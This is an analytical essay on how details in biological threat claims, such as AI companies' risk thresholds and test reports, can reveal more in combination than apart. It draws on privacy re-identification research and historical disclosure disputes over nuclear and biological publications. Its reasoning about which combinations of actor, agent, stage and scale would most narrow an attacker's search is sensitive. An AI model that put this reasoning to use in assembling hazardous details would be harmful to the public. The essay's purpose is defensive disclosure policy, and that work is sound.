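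The silo puzzle has an answer once the secret is definite. Suppose a country can deter an attack as long as 50 of its 500 missiles would survive, and an enemy can destroy every silo he can find and no others. Deterrence holds if he knows 450 locations but fails if he knows 451. No particular silo is essential, because any 50 will do, but the country has to choose its 50 in advance and keep their locations secret. A policy that treats each location on its own as unclassified has the same gap as the Army's old rule on unit ratings. Quist quotes a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin that recommended much the same remedy for production and shipping records.

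Real planners wouldn't know the critical number so exactly, so they would have to hold back more than 50 to be safe. Withholding also has drawbacks. Ashby and colleagues discuss a list of Army units that is classified as a whole, though its individual entries must stay open for the Army to work efficiently. They also doubt that hiding the combat units would be enough, because an enemy might estimate the Army's fighting strength from its communications units. Some researchers they cite consider policies of this kind fundamentally unsound.

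### Four details and 4,096 scenarios

Threat claims raise a milder version of the problem, because their details usually narrow a search rather than unlock a designed secret. Imagine a catalog of invented scenarios that lists each combination of eight kinds of actor, eight agent categories, eight stages and eight scales once, for a total of 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 entries. Suppose a reader thinks each entry is equally likely to be the one a claim describes. The four elements are then independent, meaning that learning one doesn't help the reader guess the others.

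The table shows how many scenarios remain as a claimant states more elements. An exact value identifies one of the eight possibilities, while a coarse value only narrows them to four.

| Elements stated | Scenarios left, exact values | Scenarios left, coarse values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 1 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 4 | 1 | 256 |

One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. Each exact value gives three bits, and each coarse value gives one. The four exact values together give twelve bits, enough to single out one entry in 4,096. These bits just add up, unlike in the example of the two notes, so separate details can narrow a claim to a single scenario even without synergy.

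The hazard can still jump if the reader has time to look into only ten scenarios. Suppose the hazard is 1 when ten or fewer remain and 0 otherwise. Any two exact values leave 64 scenarios, and any three leave eight. The actor and the stage therefore have an interaction of zero if nothing else is public. If someone has already published the agent category, their interaction is 1, because adding either detail leaves 64 scenarios and adding both leaves eight. A reviewer who tested the details in pairs and forgot what was already public would miss this hazard. With coarse values, all four details together leave 256 scenarios, far more than this reader can look into.

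Real elements are rarely independent. When details are correlated, each one adds less to what the others reveal, but is harder to withhold. Suppose that in the catalog only governments operate at the largest scale. A publisher who states that scale but leaves out the actor has still revealed that the actor is a government. In the extreme case, each kind of actor works at exactly one scale. The catalog then has only 512 real possibilities, and exact values for actor, category and stage are enough to identify a single one.

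Correlation can also make a combination rarer than its parts suggest. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), a paper on medical privacy, includes a sample table of twelve patients, of whom six are white and five are women. If race and sex were unrelated, one would expect two or three white women. There is only one, so anyone who knows that a white woman is in the table can find her diagnosis.

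Even narrowing to a single scenario doesn't enable the reader to carry it out. Suppose that only one of the 4,096 scenarios offers him any chance of success, and that the chance is one in a hundred. If he chose blindly, he would succeed about once in 410,000 attempts. Learning the right scenario from a claim would raise his chance to one in a hundred, which is a large gain, but no further narrowing could raise it more. If he lacks a skill that every scenario requires, his chance is zero with or without the claim. The claim may also lead him to a scenario he can't use, since it describes what the claimant tested or fears.

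### What privacy researchers have measured

Data privacy researchers have measured the effect of combining harmless facts. Many American states release hospital records without names but with each patient's ZIP code, sex and date of birth. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts alongside names and addresses. With five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birthdays, there were 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters, so most voters could expect to have a combination to themselves. The Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own research group, gives the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state, as her earliest example of such a match.

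Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that the three facts were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. The figure fell to 53% when the town replaced the ZIP code, and to 18% when the county did.

The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for the 1990 census that Sweeney had used. He couldn't explain the gap because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected that part of it arose because the full 1990 census data can't be searched by ZIP code. His own method assumes that birthdays fall evenly over the year. In a group of n people with the same ZIP code, sex and year of birth, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's birthday is then (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For a group of 200, which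 is typical for Americans under 50, the chance is about 58%.

Golle also measured what happens when the birth date is less exact. These are the shares of Americans he found to be unique by sex, place and date of birth in 2000:

| Date of birth | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Leaving out the day and month cuts the share from nearly two thirds to one in five hundred. Coarse values protect people here for the same reason as in the catalog, but these data are real, so researchers can check how well the protection works.

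The real figures also show that assuming independence can mislead. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, adds up the three facts and gets 29.7 bits, in principle enough to tell every American apart, but he warns that the sum assumes independence several times. People cluster by age and place. Golle found that a 19-year-old woman in one ZIP code of College Station, Texas, a university town, shared her sex, age and ZIP code with 3,744 others.

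A record can also be unique without revealing whose it is. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, describes a test by Sweeney's team on 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes its members' genetic data. About 579 had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The team matched these details with voter rolls and other public records and named 241 of those volunteers, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. The team had no names for the other 58%, however unusual their details. A unique record helps someone identify a person only if they have another list to match it with, much as a single remaining scenario is useful only to someone who can act on it.

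Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, goes further and limits in advance how much a series of releases can reveal. An agency adds random noise to its statistics so that no result depends much on any one person. The privacy loss of a release is at most ε if no result is more than e^ε times as likely with a given person's data as without it. For ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. Losses add up, so if the agency publishes ten such statistics about the same people, the total loss is at most 1, a factor of about 2.7. The agency can set a limit on the total loss and stop publishing when it reaches that limit.

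Under these rules Quist's sum is true, since ten releases with zero loss have a total loss of zero. But losses add up this simply only when each release uses fresh randomness. The two notes about the vans depend on the same coin toss, so together they reveal everything even though each alone reveals nothing. If the second clerk had compared the van with a new coin toss and kept that toss secret, a thief with both notes would still know nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on how publishers add noise, and plain factual statements about a threat contain none.

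### No agreed secret and no agreed reader

These measures work because privacy researchers can say what they are protecting and from whom. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes the problem using two lists, one of facts that a user must not learn and one of facts he already knows, including some that aren't in the database. Each question he asks adds to the second list, and security fails as soon as the two lists share an item.

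Both lists are hard to write for a biological threat claim. The forbidden list would have to contain every conclusion that would make an attack easier, so the finished list would itself be very dangerous. There is also no record to check results against. The Personal Genome Project could compare Sweeney's names with its own records, but nobody can look up whether a paragraph in a company's report helped somebody plan an attack.

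What a reader already knows depends on who the reader is. Quist assumed an expert who has read everything, which makes sense for protecting weapons secrets from a rival state. For biological threats, this assumption can mislead in either direction, because Lewis and colleagues showed that some facts are more dangerous when experts have them and others when unskilled people do. Differential privacy avoids having to choose a reader because its guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows. This is possible because it guarantees only that one person's data will hardly affect the results.

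The number of remaining scenarios depends on how finely the catalog divides them. Suppose somebody splits each kind of actor into two, for a total of 8,192 scenarios. A claim that gives the exact category, stage and scale would then leave sixteen scenarios instead of eight. A reader who can investigate only ten would seem harmless because he could no longer check them all, even though the claim gives him the same information as before. Possible threats have no fixed number, unlike the people in a ZIP code, whom a census can count. The count can still show which of two drafts of the same claim narrows the search more, as long as both are compared against the same catalog.

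## Which parts of a biological threat claim reveal more together than apart?

Quist quotes guidance from two American agencies that handled atomic secrets on when a collection reveals more than its parts. The guidance describes four ways this can happen, all of which can occur in threat claims. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear weapons program, warned that individually unclassified data might reveal a secret through association, or by showing a significant quantity or rate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the regulation of civilian nuclear power, treated compilations of unclassified facts as unclassified unless the compiler added something, such as the fact that the information is complete for its purpose or that it represents an official evaluation.

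### Four ways a collection reveals more

An association is a sensitive link between facts that are harmless by themselves. Suppose an AI company publishes a schedule of its biology tests, with one subject each week. Later it announces that it tightened its safeguards because of a worrying result in the second week of March. Anyone with both documents can work out which subject worried the company, which neither document reveals by itself.

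A claim can also reveal a link between tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that AI agents and specialized biological software may together have capabilities that evaluating either alone would miss. If a company reported that a certain agent worked well with a certain tool, it would disclose a connection that might appear in neither product's safety report.

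The Atomic Energy Commission gave the example of production or shipping records that each cover too little material or too short a period to matter, but are revealing when added together. For an AI company, the equivalent might be monthly figures on misuse. Suppose auditors send a model 40 harmful requests every month, and the company reports that its filters missed ten. The miss rate is 25%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. After a year of similar results, the margin falls to about 4 points, and a hostile user has a good idea of how many attempts he will need.

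Completeness matters because a reader who knows a list is complete can stop searching. Suppose a locksmith's website lists nine tools that any hardware store sells. A burglar who reads the list can't tell whether he also needs a tenth. If the locksmith adds that these nine are enough to open a certain safe, the burglar knows he needs no others. An AI company would give a similar assurance if it wrote that its model had supplied everything a beginner needed for some stage of an attack.

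Readers can learn from an official evaluation which public information to believe. Suppose crime novels describe ten ways into a certain bank vault, and only one works. A thief who tried them in random order would need 5.5 attempts on average, and would probably be caught after the first. If the bank's head of security confirms which one works, the thief needs only one attempt, even though the novels had already described the method. An AI company that confirms that a route is feasible helps an attacker in the same way, even if every component is public.

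The four call for different precautions. To hide an association or a total, the publisher has to withhold some of the pieces, as the keystone principle requires. Completeness and official evaluation are new facts that the compiler adds, and readers can't be sure of them from the pieces alone, so the publisher can release the pieces and leave out the judgment. Strictly speaking, only association and totals are mosaic effects, and the other two are what Quist called substantive value added.

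### Pairs of elements

The elements of a threat claim form six pairs. The pair of actor and stage is probably the most revealing, because it can show where that kind of actor usually fails. In the invented attack from the first section, an actor's chances of getting through the four stages were 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Publishing all four numbers would reveal that the second stage is the main obstacle.

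A company could reveal the same thing without publishing any of those numbers. Suppose it writes in one document that its model makes success at the second stage certain, and in another that the model raises this actor's overall chance of success from 1% to 10%. Since that one change made success ten times as likely, the actor's original chance at the second stage must have been one in ten. Neither statement reveals this alone, and two teams could easily publish them without noticing what they reveal together.

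Test results can also reveal more together than apart. McCaslin and colleagues wrote 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, and each criterion applies to one evaluation at a time unless they specify otherwise. Suppose a company tests the same group of beginners on four stages and they score 80%, 75%, 30% and 70%. A reader needs each score to judge that test, but must see all four to know which stage the beginners find hardest.

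*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies add warning levels between their existing thresholds, based on whether a model removes bottlenecks rather than whether it enables a complete attack. These levels would give earlier warning, but a company that announced which level its model had reached might also reveal which bottleneck the model had removed.

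One option is to publish the structure of a risk model without its numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, records the suggestion that structure is often more useful than raw values, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. For the invented attack, this would mean naming the four broad stages and explaining how they depend on each other, but keeping the probabilities private.

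Stating both the agent category and the stage narrows down the technique. A manual for art forgers might contain 60 techniques, including 20 for oil paintings and 15 for making a work look old. If the two groups were unrelated, about five techniques would belong to both. But techniques tend to cluster, and there may be only two ways to age an oil painting. A detective who mentions both the type of painting and the stage would then have nearly named the technique.

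The US policy that Lewis and colleagues described in 2018 required extra scrutiny only when a project involved both an organism on a restricted list and one of seven types of experiment. They warned that potentially hazardous work could easily fall outside the policy. A reviewer who checks only for that combination may therefore miss a project that is dangerous for some other reason.

A claim that combines the scale of an attack with the type of attacker implies that the attack is feasible. Most people know that lone attackers exist and that some diseases can kill millions, but saying that a lone attacker could kill millions also implies that one person could overcome every obstacle in between. How much this helps a hostile reader depends largely on who says it. A newspaper columnist would be speculating, though the claim may still draw attention to the idea, much as American alarm drew al-Qaeda's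 attention to biological weapons. The same claim is closer to an official evaluation when it comes from a company that has just tested its model.

The other three pairs usually reveal less. Governments already publish lists of the agents they consider most dangerous, so combining category with scale seldom reveals anything new. Combining actor with category mostly indicates what sort of weapon the claimant has in mind, and combining stage with scale reveals little until someone names the actor who must complete that stage.

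Together, the four elements can amount to a recommendation that a person like this should choose this class of agent, use AI at this stage, and expect this much harm. Leaving one out weakens the recommendation, but it also weakens the claim. In September 2026, WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Readers can't judge how serious the attempts were without knowing whether the actors were beginners or trained scientists. A broad description such as "people with graduate training" would have helped without identifying anyone.

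Coarser wording can often keep a claim testable. The examples in this table are invented.

| Combination | Coarser wording | What a reader could still test |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and stage | People with basic science training do better at planning with the model. | Whether such people, given the model at random, beat a web-search group on harmless planning tasks |
| Agent category and stage | The model helps with laboratory work on known agents. | Whether it improves people's performance on harmless, well-established laboratory tasks |
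| Scale and actor | A small group could cause more than 50 casualties. | Whether the people tested had a small group's skills, money and time |
| All four | With the model, a small group with basic training is likelier to complete the planning of an attack that uses a known agent and causes more than 50 casualties. | The improvement in planning, though not the chance that an attack would succeed |

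A claim about the scale of harm is hard to test however it is worded, because no ethical experiment can measure casualties. A reader can only check the assumptions behind the figure.

A publisher that has to make one element vaguer should usually choose the stage. Lewis and colleagues argue that when a project needs several pieces of information, the hardest pieces to discover are the most hazardous. Outsiders can guess which category and scale worry a company, but they would need testing to find out at which stage a certain kind of person fails.

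### Where two biosecurity specialists drew the line

Few people have published judgments about which details are too hazardous to discuss. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) offer some for discussion groups in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which Will Saunter adapted for a course by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact. Their general rule is that well-known information is fairly safe to discuss, but people should be careful about publicizing facts that are public but obscure. For several safe topics, they also name a related hazardous one.

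Participants may discuss the fact that some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders poorly, but a list of those suppliers would be an information hazard. The hazard comes mostly from the individual names rather than from compiling them, because one name would be enough for a customer with bad intentions and a second would add little. The interaction between names is therefore negative, as it was for two access codes to the same computer.

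Two lists can reveal something together that neither reveals alone, though. Suppose a tourist board publishes the names of all 400 museums in a country, and an insurer publishes a complete list of the 388 that have modern alarms. Neither list shows which museums lack modern alarms, but a thief can compare the two and find all twelve. The insurer's list has to be complete, because otherwise a museum missing from it might still have a modern alarm.

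Under the next boundary, Bakerlee and Alexanian let participants suppose that an imaginary virus is almost always fatal, spreads extremely easily and resists every current vaccine, all at once. Participants shouldn't speculate about the biology that would make it so. Each property makes the virus more frightening, but none helps anyone make it, so combining them adds little hazard. The boundary separates outcomes from means, and a single biological detail could cross it. In a threat claim, scale mostly describes an outcome, while a detailed account of a stage describes means.

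They also treat two AI topics differently. Participants may discuss how well language models provide information about classic biological weapons, including published ways of measuring this, but information about the models' ability to come up with new weapons could be hazardous. The number of details is the same in both cases, but changing the agent category from known to novel makes the single fact more dangerous. AI companies have since published thresholds for novel weapons, so the broad topic is now part of the public baseline, though any particular idea for a weapon is not.

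None of these boundaries clearly marks a combination effect. The safe topics even include some official compilations, such as the US government's list of restricted agents and the export control lists of the Australia Group, an association of governments. These have been public for years, so unlike the supplier list, they wouldn't give people new information.

This is only weak evidence that combination effects are rare. Bakerlee and Alexanian were writing for newcomers, who need examples they can recognize during a conversation, and a single dangerous fact is much easier to recognize than a dangerous combination. They also agree that such caution is "awful" for open inquiry, and they are fairly sure that some experienced colleagues would reasonably disagree with parts of their advice.

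### A published threshold

AI companies combine the elements whenever they write a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, an AI system meets the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons.

| Part of the claim | Anthropic's definition |
|---|---|
| Actor | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs |
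| Agent category | Novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Stage | The whole path from design to deployment |
| Scale | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Comparison | A team with only the best AI models of 2023, which would have to recruit one of perhaps hundreds of top specialists |

These elements are coarse because the category includes no organism and the stage covers the entire path without singling out a step. Actor and stage are again the most revealing pair, because the definition implies that well-funded teams are held back mainly by a lack of rare expertise. This information would be far more useful to such a team if Anthropic had named the specialty.

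The threshold is still specific enough to test. An evaluator could give teams of recent PhDs a harmless design problem, let some of them use the model and others work with a leading specialist, and compare the results. The study would be expensive, and people could disagree about how close the two groups' results must be for the model to count as a substitute.

Successive versions of a policy can also reveal more when read in order, like the chronological lists that Halperin requested. Anthropic (2026) publishes marked-up copies of many revisions on its website. A threshold from March 2025 concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs", while the current one concerns a well-resourced team. The scale of damage has changed too. The version that Anterola and colleagues compared referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A hostile reader learns little from these changes, but a critic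 can use them to check whether the company is loosening its rules.

The combination effect is clearest when a company announces that its models have reached a threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a 186-page risk report that Anthropic released on August 14. According to a news item on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly assist relevant threat actors who seek chemical or biological weapons. The announcement is vague about who these actors are, but the lower threshold in Anthropic's policy describes people with basic technical training.

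The policy defines a danger but doesn't establish whether any model poses it, and the announcement is hard to interpret without the policy. Together, they give a reader an official evaluation that names an actor and a category. The public needs this information to hold the company to its promises, but a hostile reader can also learn from it that the models may be worth trying. The phrase "acts as though" gives that reader somewhat less confirmation than a flat statement would.

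A company can avoid some of this with vaguer definitions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes its two general levels as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and introducing unprecedented new ones. These descriptions reveal less because they don't specify an actor or a stage, but an evaluator couldn't design a test from them alone.

### Which reported items need joint review?

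Developers' reports to governments can be much more detailed than thresholds. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed ten biosecurity items for developers to report. Four would go only to governments: the biological data used in training, methods of strengthening biological abilities, tests of general skill in biology, and the intended users. Six would also go to independent experts and other participating developers: how the developer tested for dangerous abilities, the results, records of use and misuse, measures to reduce those abilities, controls on users, and procedures for incidents.

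The proposal was for confidential reporting, but companies now publish more about their safety practices. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company safety frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how the company's practices fit the California and EU requirements.

Kolt and colleagues divided the items mainly to protect trade secrets, so their division is a poor guide to which items would be hazardous if made public. They would disclose the intended users only to government, although companies advertise to those users. They would share evidence of dangerous abilities with competitors as well as government.

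If developers published these items, at least three combinations would need joint review. The first is the list of training data with the account of what the developer left out. If both were exact, a reader might work out which papers the developer's experts considered too dangerous to include. On its own, a full list of biology papers is mostly a bibliography, and a general statement that the developer removed hazardous papers reassures readers without identifying those papers.

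Descriptions of test participants and their results also reveal more together than apart. The description identifies the type of actor, and the results for each task identify the stage, so a reader who combines them could learn where such people fail, even if the two appeared in separate reports.

The third combination is test results, safeguards and misuse records. Together they could show what a model can do, which safeguards it has and how often they fail. Anthropic already redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid giving threat actors too much information about current protections.

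Reviewers can assess other items one at a time. The intended users and the general procedure for reporting incidents would reveal little in any combination, while some results would be hazardous alone. For example, the list includes tests of whether a model can give instructions for making a controlled agent. A developer might publish a yes or no, with care because it is an official evaluation, but should keep the instructions private whatever else is public.

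Kolt and colleagues recognized that malicious actors might intercept reports or recipients might misuse them, so they suggested that developers tell only some government agencies about dangerous abilities. This limits what one leak can reveal. But it also means that if several agencies publish summaries, perhaps only the developer will know enough to notice what the summaries reveal together.

### Nothing that a textbook lacks?

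Joint review adds little for the wording of most thresholds, because an actor, a category, a stage and a scale, stated broadly, reveal little that a textbook lacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the published thresholds were slight variations on the question of whether AI significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. A company that adopts this wording gives a hostile reader no new information.

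Companies could probably be more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 25% for using and publishing risk models. OpenAI had named five broad stages, from ideation to release, and the assessment called for more detail, with any dangerous parts redacted.

The objection that textbooks already contain the same information fails for test results. No textbook reports what a company's newest model can do, or at which stage beginners still fail when they use it. A company that publishes such findings gives readers a new evaluation, even if it reports them only in broad categories. Its threat claim may also single out one of the hundreds of subjects that a textbook covers with equal emphasis.

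Some skeptics would add that even a good selection is useless to someone who lacks tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute how large a barrier this is. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for an attack. A single success in chemistry is weak evidence about biology, especially as nobody knows how many others tried and failed. But if practical skill is a smaller barrier than people assume, a claim that narrows the search helps an attacker more, because he is more likely to be capable of using what he finds.

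Bakerlee and Alexanian dispute the related argument that publishing hazardous information now does no harm because it will reach the textbooks eventually. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that everyone will know about in ten years anyway. Publishing it today would lengthen the period of exposure from 20 years to 30, and so increase the risk from this design by half. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but that is correct only if the 5% is the chance of a catastrophe. If it is a share of the total risk, as they first describe it, the total grows by 2.5%, for example from 10% to 10.25%. That is still a large increase from one publication. A broad threat claim would reveal far less than a complete design, and one that only repeats a published threshold would reveal nothing new.

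## What happened when assembled or partly withheld information was published?

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how far a bomb designer could get with public information alone. It asked a few recent physics PhDs to design a credible weapon from unclassified sources. Four countries had nuclear weapons by then, and American analysts worried about an unknown "Nth country" that might be next.

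### The Nth Country Experiment

The National Security Archive (2025), a research organization at George Washington University, has collected the documents that the government later released. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing. They communicated with the committee that monitored them only in writing, because the laboratory was concerned that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might accidentally give them an official judgment of which ideas were right.

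The job was supposed to take one year but took almost three. The physicists chose the harder of two basic designs, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. After the physicists finished, a veteran weapons designer told Dobson that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the one at Hiroshima.

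One of their sources was a 1960 National Planning Association report on arms control, whose title named the Nth country problem. It was written to warn about the spread of nuclear weapons, but it gave them clues as they designed one.

Nobody outside the government could object to the experiment, because it was secret. Under American law, anything the physicists wrote about weapon design was classified from the start, even though their sources were not. The laboratory treated only two facts as unclassified: that the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and that they had succeeded. In 1995 the Energy Department released part of the final report but, according to the National Security Archive, blacked out even the list of publications the physicists had used. Every publication on the list was public, but the list would add value by showing which ones, out of many thousands, had been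 worth reading.

The experiment is strong evidence that skilled people can produce a design from open sources, but weaker evidence that combining harmless facts is enough, since the physicists added three person-years of their own work. James Frank, who edited the final report, doubted that any three physicists could have done it, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He told officials that knowledge and understanding are much harder to transfer than a set of blueprints. The physicists also never built anything, and an appendix estimated that producing the bomb's fuel would take plants costing about $60 million and several hundred staff.

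Together with a few details that came out later, the public result amounts to the very specific threat claim that a few good physicists, working from open sources, can in three years design a bomb roughly the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The claim includes all four elements, and a controlled test supports it. It contains no design information, but other countries can learn from it that the attempt is worth making. The physicists listed "knowing that a bomb could be built" among their advantages over the scientists of the Second World War.

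### The magazine that asked for a fact check

The government kept the Nth Country design secret because its own employees had produced it. In 1979 it tried to keep secret an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written for *The Progressive* magazine. That February, the magazine's managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

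In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) summarized the government's claim that it could censor even public information if the facts became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". This is the broadest form of the mosaic argument because it applies to a private citizen who had never promised secrecy. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material.

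Warren sided with the government and barred the magazine from publishing the disputed passages. He thought the article might save a medium-sized country from pursuing ideas that lead nowhere, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognizing which facts were relevant, asking the right questions and guessing correctly, which meant the article contained more than its sources did.

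That part of the opinion supports protecting an expert compilation, as Quist would. It doesn't establish that a court may ban a compilation of purely public facts, because Warren also found that the article contained vital concepts that had never been public. He also relied on the atomic secrets law, which has no equivalent in biology.

Warren's main reason for acting before a full trial was what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine was an error that could be corrected later, while wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war. But he compared the worst outcome on each side without considering how likely either was. The same reasoning would justify blocking almost any fact about hydrogen bombs, however little it would help anyone build one.

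The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle out of court. It warned that recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might someday create the same conflict between the need to keep means of destruction secret and the public's need to discuss policy. Warren offered to appoint mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, the magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously refused because they would not negotiate over press freedom.

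The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had written his own account of the bomb, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it in September. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. Officials suspected that weapons scientists had been leaking. One man quoted in *H-BOMB SCIENTISTS SUSPECTED OF LEAKS*, a press clipping from the CIA's files, said the writers might instead have used the same public materials, which would explain any mistakes that matched Morland's.

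The lawsuit probably revealed more than silence would have. Without it, readers would have had to guess whether a freelance writer had got the physics right. Warren wrote in his published opinion that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation, and that no correct description of the American design had appeared before. The magazine had asked the government to check the article's accuracy, and the government in effect did so in open court. Government lawyers also gave the judge secret documents, and later called some of them more sensitive than the article.

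Five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979. India and North Korea have since said they tested one, though experts have questioned both claims. No public evidence connects either program to Morland's article.

### A road map through the milk supply

A similar dispute arose over biology in 2005. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, had modeled a hypothetical terrorist attack on the American milk supply. They estimated how many people it could harm and compared ways to prevent it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) accepted their paper and, according to BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online*, planned to publish it on May 25.

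Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, objected to the paper in a letter to the head of the Academy. He called it a "road map for terrorists" and said publishing it was against the country's interests, according to Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. The journal held the paper for four weeks at the department's request but made no substantive changes. It published the paper on June 28, as McCook reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*.

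Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, explained the decision in an editorial. He accepted that the paper's estimates might be too high because the industry had improved safety since 2001. But federal guidelines for dairies were voluntary, and he thought there was "everything to be gained by alerting the public and state governments", who could help the industry reach full compliance (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). He also argued that a terrorist could already find the paper's useful facts with an ordinary web search.

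This last argument doesn't fully answer Simonson, because a model that combines public figures can produce an estimate of harm that appears in none of the sources. Alberts's first argument is better, because in it he accepts that the paper added something and claims that defenders would gain more from it than attackers. Dairies and regulators could act on the paper straight away, while an attacker would still need materials, skill and opportunity.

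The public may not have needed the whole paper. Wein asked people whether removing the threat was worth an extra cent on a half-gallon of milk. Voters could answer that with an estimate of the harm and the cost of preventing it, much as Warren thought citizens could debate nuclear policy without bomb designs. Other researchers also needed the assumptions behind the estimate, because they couldn't check it without them.

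The delay did little to keep the scenario secret. Wein had already described it in a *New York Times* opinion essay in May, and the National Academies' *Addressing Foodborne Threats to Health* (2006) reports that the late publication added to the controversy. No attack of the kind he modeled is publicly known.

### The bird flu papers

The Academy wanted its new biosecurity advisers to use the milk paper as a case study. The federal government had just set up its own board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which in 2007 proposed questions for reviewing hazardous papers. The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had studied how H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes from person to person, might become able to spread among mammals. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

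In December 2011 the board advised both journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never recommended this before. Many influenza researchers objected that health agencies needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board's plan therefore required a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them, and the government couldn't find a quick one that was compatible with export control and public records laws.

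Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits, some of it confidential. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's, concluding that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

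By the time the board asked about enabling, much of the narrowing had already happened. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and the dispute made them famous. A censored paper would still have shown that the work was possible and who had done it. In the hands of another skilled laboratory, that knowledge might have been a large part of the hazard, as it was with the Nth Country physicists. People without such skills might have had little use for even the full paper. Partial withholding helps most against people in between, who could follow a method but not devise one, and nobody knows how many there were.

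In March the board was judging different manuscripts and had learned that its preferred compromise was impractical, so its change of position doesn't prove that the first advice was wrong. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterward that officials had arranged the meeting in a way that favored publication. No known outbreak or attack has been traced to either paper.

### What did al-Qaeda learn from American warnings?

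Simonson and the biosecurity board both worried about what a terrorist might do with a publication, but neither had a terrorist's own account. The closest is an April 1999 message attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. Its author wrote that al-Qaeda "only became aware of" chemical and biological weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make.

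The message came from a computer that Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled the city in late 2001. The newspaper described the computer's contents that December, and Cullison wrote about them again in *The Atlantic* in 2004. The message is a better source than a confession under interrogation or a boast to a journalist, because its writer was addressing a colleague privately and had no reason to expect American readers.

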